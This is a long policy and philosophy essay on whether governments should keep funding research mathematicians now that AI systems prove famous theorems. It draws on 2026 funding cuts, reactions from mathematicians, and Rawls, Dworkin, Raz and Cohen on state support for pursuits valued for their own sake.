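According to the Boston Review essay, American universities lost 200 mathematics PhDs in one year because of cuts to graduate programs. The essay gives no source for the number, but it is plausible. American universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, so a loss of 200 would be a fall of about a tenth.

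Graduate programs in other fields are shrinking too. Physics Today's *Physics, astronomy graduate admissions in the US expected to shrink* (2025) reports that department heads expected about 600 fewer new graduate students in physics and astronomy in autumn 2025. Harvard cut its PhD places by 75% in the sciences and 60% in the humanities, according to Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* (2025). Axios also quotes the education researcher Julie Posselt, who thinks the trend began before the Trump administration.

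Universities may admit fewer PhD students even if Congress never approves the proposed cuts. A PhD usually takes five or six years, and the Association of American Universities explains that a department can't know how many students it can support for that long if the government might cancel grants midway. The resulting drop in graduates takes years to appear and is slow to reverse.

### The White House's plan for science

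Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age* in July 2026 as a successor to Bush's report. He argues that American research has come to depend on "a narrow set of legacy institutions", chiefly universities, and that the government should put individual scientists first. He would give more money to start-ups, independent research organisations and new institutes. He also wants faster grants, more prizes, and "golden tickets" that let one reviewer back an unusual proposal a panel might reject.

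Kratsios has a reasonable complaint about overheads. At a rate of 50%, a university can receive up to 50 cents for buildings and administration on top of each dollar for research. A university usually charges the same rate for all research on its campus, so a mathematician who needs only a desk and a blackboard can generate as much overhead per dollar as a chemist with a laboratory. But the money also helps pay for libraries and staff, which the university would otherwise have to fund some other way.

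Mathematics is Kratsios's leading example of what AI can do for science. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a computer can do the checking once someone has translated the proof into a formal language. That translation used to be very slow. In early 2024, mathematicians began translating a proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. After 18 months, more than 20 people had made only partial progress. A start-up using AI then finished it in three weeks. Kratsios expects computer checking to let large groups of strangers work together, because they won't need to trust each other's proofs. He hopes other sciences will adopt similar methods.

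The example concerns how mathematicians work, so the accompanying budget memorandum is more relevant to who should pay them. In it, Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, tell agencies to favour foundational research, where "payoffs are long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately". This is essentially Nelson and Arrow's argument. Kratsios also considers universities well suited to curiosity-driven research, and corporate laboratories less so.

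The administration's budget does the opposite of what the memorandum recommends. NSF's 2027 request would cut the agency's spending on basic research from about $5.4 billion to $2.2 billion. Kratsios also wants more graduate research fellowships, but the request would reduce funding for them.

Critics have concentrated on universities. The public policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy thinks Kratsios and Trump want to destroy them and have "no respect for basic research", as quoted in Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report* (2026). Her criticism is unfair to what Kratsios wrote, since he repeatedly praises basic research and proposes institutes for it, but it is more understandable as a reaction to the budget. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, objects to the weaker role for peer review. Tess DeBlanc Knowles of the Atlantic Council argues that experiments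 with funding methods cannot make up for a drastic loss of funds. For pure mathematics, she is probably right. New institutes might serve some mathematicians better than universities do, but they would need money, and they would not have fees from thousands of calculus students to help pay salaries.

### The humanities as a precedent

Some people expect governments to start funding pure mathematics the way they fund history or literature. In Morning Coffee's *What Is the Future of Mathematics?* (2026), a software developer and amateur mathematician predicts that once AI can prove almost anything, mathematics will survive at universities as a human pursuit, with funding like that of the humanities. The post cites an analysis in which the federally funded share of humanities research shrank by 61% between 2011 and 2023, compared with 11% in science and engineering. A 61% fall would take the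 share from, for example, 20% to about 8%.

Public funding for mathematics could fall much further before it reached the level of funding for the humanities. The National Endowment for the Humanities has a total budget of $207 million, less than NSF's mathematics division alone had in the mid-2020s. The endowment's research programs receive $17.5 million, about a fourteenth of what the division had. The administration proposed closing the endowment in 2026, but Congress kept it open.

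Humanities departments have survived with little federal money because universities pay their staff to teach. Mathematics departments could do the same, and they may be in a stronger position because students in engineering, economics and many other subjects have to take their courses. But required courses do not guarantee support for research. Most American universities require a writing course, and many hire part-time or temporary staff to teach it, with no paid time for research. If universities did the same with calculus, they would still employ many mathematicians but would no longer pay them to do research.

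## What is left of the case for paying mathematicians when AI proves the theorems?

AI has removed much of the reason to pay people to find proofs. There is still a good case for paying some people to understand mathematics, teach it and judge how others use it. But that case doesn't show that the world needs as many research mathematicians as it has now.

### What AI had proved by December 2026

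In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Noga Alon of Princeton called it "arguably the best known problem" in its branch of geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow and carries a $1 million prize.

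On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Thompson's *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026) quotes the French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research."

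A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers occur, was produced with AI in November. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) also counts a more general version of the hypothesis among AI's recent results.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025.

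### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians writing for each other skip steps that a reader can fill in. A program such as Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language, doesn't allow this. Every step has to follow from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier step by a fixed rule. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, adds them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrites this as 2(m + n), which is even. Lean checks that the distributive law permits the rewriting.

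A person who trusts Lean only has to check that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should. If someone mistakenly defined "even" as "divisible by 1", Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns about such errors in translating between human concepts and computer code.

Each step is simple, but a long proof can have so many steps that nobody sees how it works as a whole. The start-up Math Inc produced a 200,000-line Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's results on how densely spheres can fit together in 8 and 24 dimensions. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 14 working weeks, and the reader would still have to work out which lines contain the main ideas. People already understood Viazovska's original proof, but when AI solves an open problem, there may be no human version to consult. In July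 2026, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, said the field was "very, very close" to having a major result that is proved and verified but that no human can explain.

Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. William Thurston, a Fields Medal winner, thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true.

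### If the public only wants true results

If mathematicians' only job is to find out which statements are true, the public should pay whoever does it best. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, mocks this idea by imagining a society that divides its mathematics budget between computer models, humans and planks of wood according to how much truth each can produce. It argues that mathematics is a human practice, so machines cannot take over all of it, just as they cannot take over all dancing. That is a good reason to think people will go on doing mathematics, but a poor reason to pay them, since most people who dance are not paid for it.

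Cheap proofs also weaken the economic argument for public funding. In the earlier example, no company would spend $200,000 on a theorem that saves it $5,000. If AI can prove the theorem for $2,000, any of the companies will pay for it. The argument still applies to very expensive proofs and to results that nobody yet knows how to use. The mathematician Matt Baker reports in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that the Navier–Stokes proof took millions of dollars' worth of computing. But a government that wanted more such results could buy computing time instead of hiring mathematicians.

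The value of a mathematical result without an explanation depends on what the result is for. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations for containing plasma if that brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the mathematics for another century. He would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. Most number theorists already believe it, so they would learn more from an explanation of why it is true than from confirmation that it is.

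### Understanding as the product

Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) makes the best-known case that proving theorems is not the purpose of mathematics. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote, in a passage that Collas quotes. He drew partly on his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but he was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the field and it died, so his theorems led to fewer people understanding the subject.

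The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, supports this view. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. One of the five values it lists is that mathematical research produces understanding and judgement in a community of experts as well as a body of results. The declaration argues that people need this expertise to use mathematics effectively and to ask new questions. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to reserve authorship for humans, and it asks governments to fund public computing so that researchers don't depend on a few companies.

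In September, 25 Fields medallists went further in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao, one of the signers, posted on his blog. They called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When someone solved a famous problem, others have usually spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce too many answers for this process to keep up, and that ideas nobody develops will never become part of mathematics. More than 7,000 people signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

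The British medallist Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that there is a crisis but disputes that understanding is the only proper goal. He says some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems. He is closer to the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong.

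Gowers fears for mathematical culture. In a blog post in July, he imagined a literature that keeps growing with "no corresponding community of human experts", so that most of mathematics would be like the old papers nobody reads any more. But he doesn't think mathematicians' enjoyment is a good enough reason to resist. He worried that arguing this way would mean asking the world to do mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of its population gets great pleasure from it.

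That concession matters because understanding and pleasure are hard to separate. The essay in Boston Review suggests that mathematicians often talk about understanding because it sounds more respectable than play. Nine in ten of the year's NSF grant proposals from its author's department used the word "understand" in the abstract. If understanding is partly another name for pleasure, a case for public money has to show that other people benefit.

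### The theorem economy and two economists

Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues that mathematicians create value through new concepts but reward each other for proving theorems. He considers a set of definitions his best work, yet his reputation came from using them to settle a well-known conjecture. Rewarding theorems worked because hardly anyone could prove a hard one without a new idea. Now that AI can prove theorems, a proof is no longer good evidence of a new idea.

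AI has also removed the reward for cleaning up formal proofs. Volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library had spent a long time formalising Viazovska's theorems when Math Inc announced that it had finished first. Someone still has to turn Math Inc's 200,000 lines of code into something others can read and reuse, but they will not get the credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal proof, warned that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland".

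The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, thinks mathematicians can fix this themselves by giving status, pay and promotions to people who explain theorems that AI has already proved. He argues that how well mathematicians adapt matters more than what AI companies decide.

Many mathematicians accept much of this. Gowers has proposed giving more credit to people who explain machine results than to people who generate them, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want hiring departments to rely less on publication lists and more on talks, discussion and mentoring. Levent Doğan, one of the two respondents in *Proofs and Prompts*, finds it strange for a profession to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it.

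Mathematicians decide who gets their prizes and promotions, but not how many mathematicians are paid. Cowen expects funding to rise in the medium term because mathematics suddenly matters more, especially if AI makes a discovery that threatens encryption. Bessis expects students to leave and funding to run out. American evidence so far is closer to Bessis's prediction, but NSF's mathematics grants began to fall before AI had solved any famous problem, so the decline is weak evidence about the effects of AI.

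Another economist, Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, doubts that much was lost when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He argues that people had worked on it for so long that the search should already have produced most of its benefits. But Fermat's Last Theorem was more than 350 years old when Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, and his methods transformed number theory.

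Gans also asks why nobody complained when Grigori Perelman solved another of the prize problems in 2002. Baker quotes a partial answer from Tao, who says mathematicians usually pose a problem because working on it and then digesting the solution tend to lead to further discoveries. Other mathematicians spent years studying the methods Perelman used on one problem, but they can't give the same attention to hundreds of solutions that arrive on one day. This argument would be much weaker if AI companies released results more slowly and explained them better.

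Gans's best point is that people can still work on a problem after someone has solved it. An example from Gowers's childhood supports this. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences, 7, 19, 37, 61, and then the differences of those, 12, 18, 24, which go up by 6 each time. He proved nothing, and Euler had proved the case of cubes two centuries earlier, but discovering the pattern himself helped Gowers understand such sequences much better later.

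However, Gowers didn't know that anyone had solved the case of cubes. Gans admits that people may lack the self-control to struggle with a problem when they could look up the answer. Doctoral students also need something new to show employers, and AI now solves many of the manageable problems that supervisors used to give them. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that departments examine students on what they understand, in which case a solved problem could serve almost as well as an open one.

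### Who benefits from human understanding?

People who use mathematics mostly don't need to understand the proofs. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind and the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, points out that even mathematicians rely on theorems they have never fully understood. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compares the change to satellite navigation, which lets everyone find their position without any expertise.

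Nguyen is right about most individual uses, but somebody has to know what a theorem states and when it applies. Suppose a bank uses a theorem that holds only for prices that move smoothly. When prices jump, the bank's estimate of risk may be badly wrong, even though the theorem is true and Lean has checked the proof. The bank needs one person who knows about the condition, or an AI system that reliably points it out, but not a staff who can prove the theorem.

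This benefit therefore requires few people. Ten specialists who understand a subject well can advise thousands of users and write the textbook for everyone else. They would need colleagues to argue with and students to replace them, which is why the Leiden Declaration emphasises communities rather than individual geniuses.

The case for paying mathematicians becomes weaker if AI can also explain proofs well. Bessis reports that the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt expects AI to produce papers as good as the best few within several years. In *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would work until they understood the answers, so their job "would not be done, not even close". They would certainly have plenty left to learn,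 but this work would be studying, for which universities usually charge.

AI may not remain bad at explaining. In April, Bessis judged that it had almost no ability to turn a raw machine proof into reusable mathematics, though he expected this to change eventually. Barak, in his Windows on Theory essay, thinks AI will compress its discoveries into abstractions that people can grasp, much as earlier scientists made quantum mechanics teachable to undergraduates. If so, people will be able to understand more with fewer experts paid to explain it.

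But even a perfect explanation is useless to someone who hasn't spent the time to learn it. If a society wants people who understand advanced mathematics, some of its members have to spend years studying it, and they need an income while they do. So even if AI explains its proofs well, human understanding is still a reason to pay mathematicians, but only if the rest of society has some reason to want people who understand advanced mathematics.

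### Trained people and human control

The most popular reason to keep paying mathematicians is safety. Braverman argues that society used to need mathematically trained people to build complex systems and will now need them to keep humans in charge of those systems. He wants them spread across industry, government and everyday life as "defense in depth". Barak also thinks people need a good education to stay in control of their future, and Loh wants a human expert wherever AI controls something important. The Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has a similar concern. On the day he received his Fields Medal in July, he announced that he was going to work on AI safety, and he encourages others to do the same.

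This is a good argument for teaching mathematics to many people, but a less convincing one for funding research in pure mathematics. Someone who checks an AI system that runs a power grid needs statistics and engineering far more than the theory of prime numbers. Braverman's side could answer that years of research teach people to find the flaw in a long and plausible argument, whatever its subject. Researchers could test that by planting errors in AI-written safety reports and comparing how many errors number theorists and engineers find. If the engineers did just as well, the money would be better spent on them.

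Barak gives another reason to keep human researchers. Basic research can take decades to pay off, so a government that replaced its mathematicians with AI might not know for that long whether the AI was doing the job as well. By then most of the experts would have retired, and training new ones takes about ten years from the start of a degree. A country might therefore keep some mathematicians as insurance. That justifies only limited spending, which should fall as evidence about AI's reliability accumulates.

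### Teaching

Baker points out that most universities still employ many mathematicians mainly to teach undergraduate courses. AI's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't directly affect that, because mechanical engineers, for example, still need to learn calculus.

AI could reduce the demand for teachers in other ways. Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard whom Bessis quotes, says fewer students now come to office hours or ask for tutoring, and that students do very well on homework but far worse in exams. He doubts that research mathematics will last as a profession outside the most elite universities. Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful. Students have had excellent online lectures for years and AI tutors more recently, yet universities still teach in person. Donors have also endowed some mathematics posts permanently, and universities generally can't use that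 money for anything else.

Baker thinks people who devote their lives to mathematics will remain the best people to teach it. That is plausible for graduate courses but less so for first-year calculus, where patience and clear explanation probably matter more than research. Universities could therefore keep the teaching and drop much of the research. Suppose a department has 40 mathematicians who each spend half their time teaching and half on research. If the university raises the teaching share to 80%, 25 of them can do the same amount of teaching, and research falls from the equivalent of 20 full-time people to 5.

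### Deciding what to ask

Mathematicians and AI researchers at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 broadly agreed that choosing the right concepts and questions was still a job for humans, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, expects mathematicians to keep inventing theories while AI fills in the technical details.

Tsimerman doubts that this division of labour will last. He points out that people used to say AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would manage competition problems but never research. He thinks AI will "very shortly" be better than professional mathematicians at what they do now, and he doesn't expect the profession to survive in its present form. Baker, too, expects AI to become at least as creative as the best humans. Given the results of the past six months, it would be unwise to justify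 paying anyone by what AI can't do yet.

Braverman's argument avoids that problem. He writes that even if AI proposes better questions than people do, it can't decide what matters to people. He compares the value of a proof to the price of gold. If someone invented alchemy, the price would collapse, and nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. Mathematicians may likewise decide that a raw proof is now worth less and a good explanation more.

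He is right that people have to decide what they care about, but they can do that without being paid. Millions of people decide which films matter to them, and they buy their own tickets. Mathematics is harder to judge, because someone who doesn't understand a conjecture can hardly care whether it is true. That supports paying some people to study what AI produces and recommend the best. Gowers imagines future mathematicians selecting from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and writing books about it. A few hundred good authors could cover a lot of mathematics, though Braverman would say their judgement is credible only if many other people are doing mathematics too.

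### Some experts, or as many as now?

Braverman estimates that the United States has about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, and he thinks the worry about wasted money is overblown. The cost is indeed small. If each of them earned $120,000 and spent half their time on research, as in the earlier example, that research would cost $480 million a year, or about $1.40 for each American. But a low cost doesn't show how many mathematicians to pay for, and neither does Hardy's remark about a few university dons.

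It is better to ask how many people it takes to keep the subject alive. The table is based on an assumed career of 35 years after qualifying. The numbers of specialist areas and of experts in each are only illustrative.

| Specialist areas | Experts in each | Experts worldwide | New experts needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 143 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 571 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 714 |
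| 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 2,857 |

In the first row, the whole world would need fewer research mathematicians than the United States has today, while in the last row it might need more than the world has now. Nobody seems to have counted the world's research mathematicians, but Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, finds it plausible that about 250,000 people have a doctorate in mathematics, and many of them don't do research. There would have to be more doctoral students than the last column shows, because a department can't tell in advance who will become an expert. If one in five does, the first row requires about 700 new doctorates a year worldwide, roughly a third of the number American universities award.

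Ten experts may be too few. If three of them retire and two move to AI companies, a student has little reason to join the other five, and the area may die as foliations did. But the choice between 500 areas and 2,000 is harder to defend to taxpayers, because it depends on whether anyone outside an area would miss it. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) criticizes mathematicians for talking too much about their feelings and too little about their livelihoods and what they do for the public. Those who teach engineers or check AI systems can easily name a public benefit, but a specialist whose subject has no users and few students can say only that it is worth understanding for its own sake.

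## May a state pay for research that is valued only for its own sake?

Most of the philosophers discussed below would let a democratic government pay for research valued only for its own sake, at least if voters approve, but none of their arguments implies that mathematicians have a right to the money.

Suppose that human research in pure mathematics no longer has any practical benefit. AI proves every useful theorem and explains it to anyone who needs it, and studying prime numbers does not help anyone learn to control AI. The only remaining reason for people to do mathematics is that some of them find it beautiful and want to understand it.

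### The neutrality objection

State neutrality is the view that a government should not favour some ways of living as better than others. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, and a government that takes sides fails to treat them as free and equal. *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (Hume, 2024) gives the example of a state that forces everyone to observe the Sabbath.

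A grant is much less intrusive than a Sabbath law, but taxpayers can make a similar complaint about it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Hume quotes, wrote that no government should justify spending by assuming it is "more worthwhile to look at Titian on the wall" than to watch football on television. His objection could also apply to number theory. If a mathematician and a birdwatcher each receive a UBI of $12,000, and the government pays the mathematician another $48,000 because mathematics is admirable, the birdwatcher has to help pay for a pursuit that they may find dull.

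Without a UBI, the mathematician could reply that the grant only provides free time, which people with low incomes can't afford. A UBI weakens this reply because it gives everyone the same means to pursue whatever they like. In 1995 the philosopher Harry Brighouse made a similar point about arts programs meant to enliven a poor city. He objected that they would favour art lovers, and he thought justice required redistributing wealth and letting the residents decide how to use it.

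Neutrality restricts a government's aims but not the effects of its policies. A new road helps drivers more than cyclists, but a government can build it for a reason that everyone can accept, such as making it easier to get around. Governments could defend funding mathematics in the same way as long as it helped engineers and cryptographers, but they would need another reason to fund research without such benefits.

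### Rawls and the exchange branch

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) rejects perfectionism, the view that a government may promote activities because they are excellent or valuable in themselves. He asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it or what they would value. He argues that they would not agree to maximise achievement in art and science, because they might turn out to have a religion or way of life that they would have to sacrifice for this goal.

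Rawls says it is often "beyond question" that one person's work is better than another's, but he thinks this does not entitle the better one to a larger share of income. In his view, people who love a science may join together as members of a religion do, and live on fees and donations. He says justice does not permit a government to subsidise universities, institutes, opera or the theatre for their intrinsic value if other people bear the cost and get nothing in return. His words clearly cover mathematics, though he doesn't single it out.

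He finds a moderate perfectionism, which weighs excellence against other considerations, "not easy to argue against". One of his objections to it is that standards of excellence are too unsettled to guide politics. Mathematicians agree on whether a proof is correct and often on which theorems are deep, but this doesn't answer the objection, because agreement about which mathematics is best doesn't show that any of it is better than birdwatching.

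Rawls does allow another way to fund such research. He imagines an "exchange branch" of government, a separate assembly that considers only projects that justice does not require. Every proposal must include a plan for who will pay for it, and it passes only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agrees. The rule comes from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people considers a number theory seminar that costs $20,000 a year. One hundred of them would each pay up to $300 for it, and the other 900 don't want it. A tax of $20 on everybody would not win unanimous consent, because 900 people would be paying for something they don't want. Everyone could consent to a tax of $200 on the 100 enthusiasts, who would each pay $100 less than the seminar is worth to them. If the seminar were worth only $150 to each enthusiast, their total of $15,000 would not cover the cost, and no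 division of the tax could win everyone's consent.

In this assembly, people may support mathematics just because they think it is glorious, since nobody pays without consenting. The tax is still useful because many enthusiasts would give money only if they knew that others would too. If only one American in a hundred wanted to fund the NSF's mathematics division, each of them would have to pay $73 a year, instead of the 73 cents each would pay if all Americans shared the bill.

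Pamuk points out in *Justifying Public Funding for Science* (2018) that the unanimity rule gives people a reason to lie. An enthusiast who pretends not to care about number theory avoids the tax and can still read the published proofs. If enough people do this, the seminar closes even though it is worth more to them than it costs. Rawls acknowledges such difficulties.

The exchange branch also assumes that incomes are already fair. If nearly all income went to the owners of computers, as Restrepo expects under full automation, their tastes would largely decide which research received funding. One billionaire who liked number theory could outbid thousands of people who lived on a UBI and preferred Babylonian astronomy.

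### Letting the majority decide

In his later work, according to Pamuk, Rawls accepted that an ordinary democratic vote could fund such projects. Once a society has secured justice, its voters may devote "large resources to grand projects in art and science". The British philosopher Brian Barry defended majority rule by arguing that people can subsidise each other's interests, as when opera lovers help pay for a football stadium and football fans help pay for an opera house. Everyone has reason to accept this system if they have a fair chance of being in the majority some of the time.

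Mathematicians would seldom be in a majority, and they are too few to offer football fans much in return for their support. They would therefore depend on people who don't do mathematics but are glad that somebody does. A majority that chose to fund mathematics would also be free to withdraw the money later.

Some defenders of neutrality think that even a majority vote would not justify such funding. Jonathan Quong, whose view Hume describes, thinks that neutrality applies to everyday decisions such as where to build a park. On this view, a parliament misuses its power if it funds mathematics only for its intrinsic value.

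Pamuk thinks Rawls was wrong to put science in the same category as opera. Governments need science to make policy, citizens need it to check what officials tell them, and the questions scientists choose influence which problems reach politics. These are good reasons to fund climate research, but they give little support to number theory that has no practical use, so Pamuk's argument still leaves pure mathematics in the same category as opera.

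### Dworkin on a rich culture

Dworkin tried to defend arts funding without claiming that art is better than football. In his 1985 essay "Can a Liberal State Support Art?", he compared a culture to a shared language, because it supplies the ideas and forms that people use to understand their lives and imagine other ones. A richer culture gives everyone more to choose from, including people who never enter a museum. Later generations can't ask for possibilities they have never heard of, so he argued that the present generation should pass on a culture at least as rich as the one it inherited. In *A Matter of Principle*, a review of Dworkin's essays in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams notes the condition that the state must not support one kind of art as more excellent than another.

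Dworkin's essay is about art, but its argument extends fairly well to mathematics. People who have never proved a theorem talk about infinity, exponential growth and a fourth dimension, and a society in which nobody understood these ideas would be poorer. A mathematical tradition is also hard to restart once its experts are gone.

But the argument supports only modest spending. A few experts in each area might be enough to keep the shared language rich, and little of the past century's pure mathematics has entered ordinary speech. Dworkin's condition also prevents mathematicians from claiming priority. A government that wanted a rich culture would have as much reason to preserve Sanskrit poetry or traditional boatbuilding.

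Brighouse doubts that a neutral defence of arts funding can work in practice. He argues that when justice doesn't require a policy, citizens must be able to see, with little room for suspicion, that the government's reasons for it are neutral. That is difficult with art because people speak of Christian, Muslim and communist art, while nobody associates highways with a religion or ideology. Brighouse was writing about the arts, and mathematics does better on this test because people don't associate theorems with a religion or ideology either. Taxpayers may still suspect that highly educated officials are funding what highly educated people enjoy. Hume replies that people also suspect favouritism over roads, especially when a highway runs through their own neighbourhood and not a politician's, yet few conclude that governments should stop building roads.

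Quong objects that arts funding mostly provides private benefits, because a gallery or an opera house can charge for admission. Hume answers that subsidised trains benefit their passengers privately but also give everyone cleaner air. Quong's objection applies less to mathematics, because anyone can use a published proof for free. However, to justify state funding, a benefit that is open to all must also be one that citizens have a common interest in, since, as Hume points out, a theocracy's religious broadcasts are open to everyone too.

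Hume's own defence of arts funding is that art helps people understand fellow citizens whose lives differ from theirs. Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, for example, gives white readers some sense of what it was like to be a black man in the segregated United States. This argument applies poorly to mathematics, because people learn almost nothing about their fellow citizens from a theorem about primes.

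### Raz's perfectionism

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz rejected neutrality. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, describes how Raz combined liberalism with the view that a state should promote its citizens' good. Raz put great weight on autonomy, which he understood as people shaping their own lives by choosing from an adequate range of worthwhile options. Many of these options, such as playing the violin in an orchestra, exist only because other people keep a practice going.

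Raz's argument concerns worthwhile activities in general, but it applies easily to mathematics. A research mathematician needs colleagues, seminars and journals as well as free time. This is probably the best reply to the claim that a UBI already treats everyone equally. A UBI gives a birdwatcher and a mathematician the same money, but the mathematician, unlike the birdwatcher, also needs seminars that may not exist without further state support.

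Even so, an adequate range of options need not include every option. Someone who can't join a community of number theorists might still study philosophy, compose music or play chess. On Raz's view, a government may support mathematics, but it would have to do so only if too few worthwhile pursuits of that kind were left.

Critics such as Gerald Gaus object that taxes are coercive, so the government owes each taxpayer a justification. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* replies that this kind of support is only indirectly coercive and can be justified. People would have to pay a small tax to support mathematics, but nobody would have to study it. The objection is therefore much less serious than it would be against a Sabbath law, though even a tax of 73 cents needs a good reason.

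ArtsJournal's *Liberal arts* (2026) quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel in support of using ordinary taxes for things that are good in themselves. It also criticises guaranteed incomes for artists as a refusal to judge what is worth supporting. A UBI likewise makes no such judgement, since it pays the number theorist and the surfer alike, and this is its main attraction for a defender of neutrality.

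### Is mathematics an expensive taste?

A mathematician might make a more personal claim. Surfers can buy a board for a few hundred dollars, but someone who wants to do research in number theory may need ten years of training. If teaching costs $15,000 a year, the total is $150,000, or twelve and a half years of a UBI of $12,000 a year. An equal payment seems to leave the would-be mathematician with a worse chance of a satisfying life than the surfer.

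Philosophers call this the problem of expensive tastes. Rawls imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is miserable without fine wines and exotic dishes. A government that tried to make them equally happy would have to give the second more money, which seems unfair to the first. Dworkin concluded that governments should equalise resources instead of happiness, and that people should pay for their ambitions out of their equal share. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have. Most mathematicians are glad to love mathematics, so on this view they would get nothing extra.

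Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argues that people should be compensated for being worse off through bad luck, but not through choice. Someone who needs dialysis shouldn't have to pay for it, but someone who shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London food shop, because they can't be bothered to walk to a street market should bear the cost. Cohen thinks a taste can be bad luck too. In one example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography.

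Applied to mathematics, Cohen's test gives different results for different people. Children don't choose to love numbers, but a student of 20 can choose whether to begin ten years of training. Someone who would be just as happy playing chess has no claim to a subsidy, while someone who has tried cheaper pursuits and finds them empty may have one. According to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight 2009), Cohen later came to think that even a chosen taste can deserve compensation if it rests on a judgement that the thing is valuable. Most mathematicians would qualify, since they believe that number theory is worth the effort.

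A sailor who sincerely believes that ocean racing is the finest thing a person can do would have the same claim, and a racing yacht costs far more than $150,000. Cohen argues for compensating people for being worse off, whatever they love, so his argument gives mathematics no special status. Dworkin's rule is easier to apply, because officials don't have to find out who could have been happy with chess.

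Cohen's distinction also matters for people who have already trained. He counts bad luck as unfair unless it results from a risk that the person could have avoided. Someone who began a doctorate in 2016 knew that academic jobs were scarce, but could hardly have foreseen how many famous problems AI would solve in 2026. That person has much the same claim to help as a bank clerk whose job has disappeared. A student who begins in 2027 has a weaker claim, because they know the risk.

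### What a mathematician costs when machines do the work

Other people give something up to fund a mathematician's post. When labour is scarce, they mainly give up the work the mathematician would otherwise have done. A good mathematician could design bridges or teach children, and a society that needs bridges and teachers loses a lot by paying that person to study primes.

If machines can do the work the mathematician would otherwise do, society loses much less. The mathematician would need food and a home even without doing mathematics, and the UBI already pays for them. The table assumes that people's pay equals the value of their work. It leaves out the $12,000 UBI because the mathematician receives it in every case.

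| Situation | Value of the other work lost | Mathematician's gain over the next best option | What everyone else gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another job would pay $100,000, and research pays the same | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Machines can do the other job for $15,000, and research pays $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| There is no other job, and the mathematician lives on the UBI | $0 | $0 | $0 |
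| There is no other job, and research pays $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 | $48,000 |

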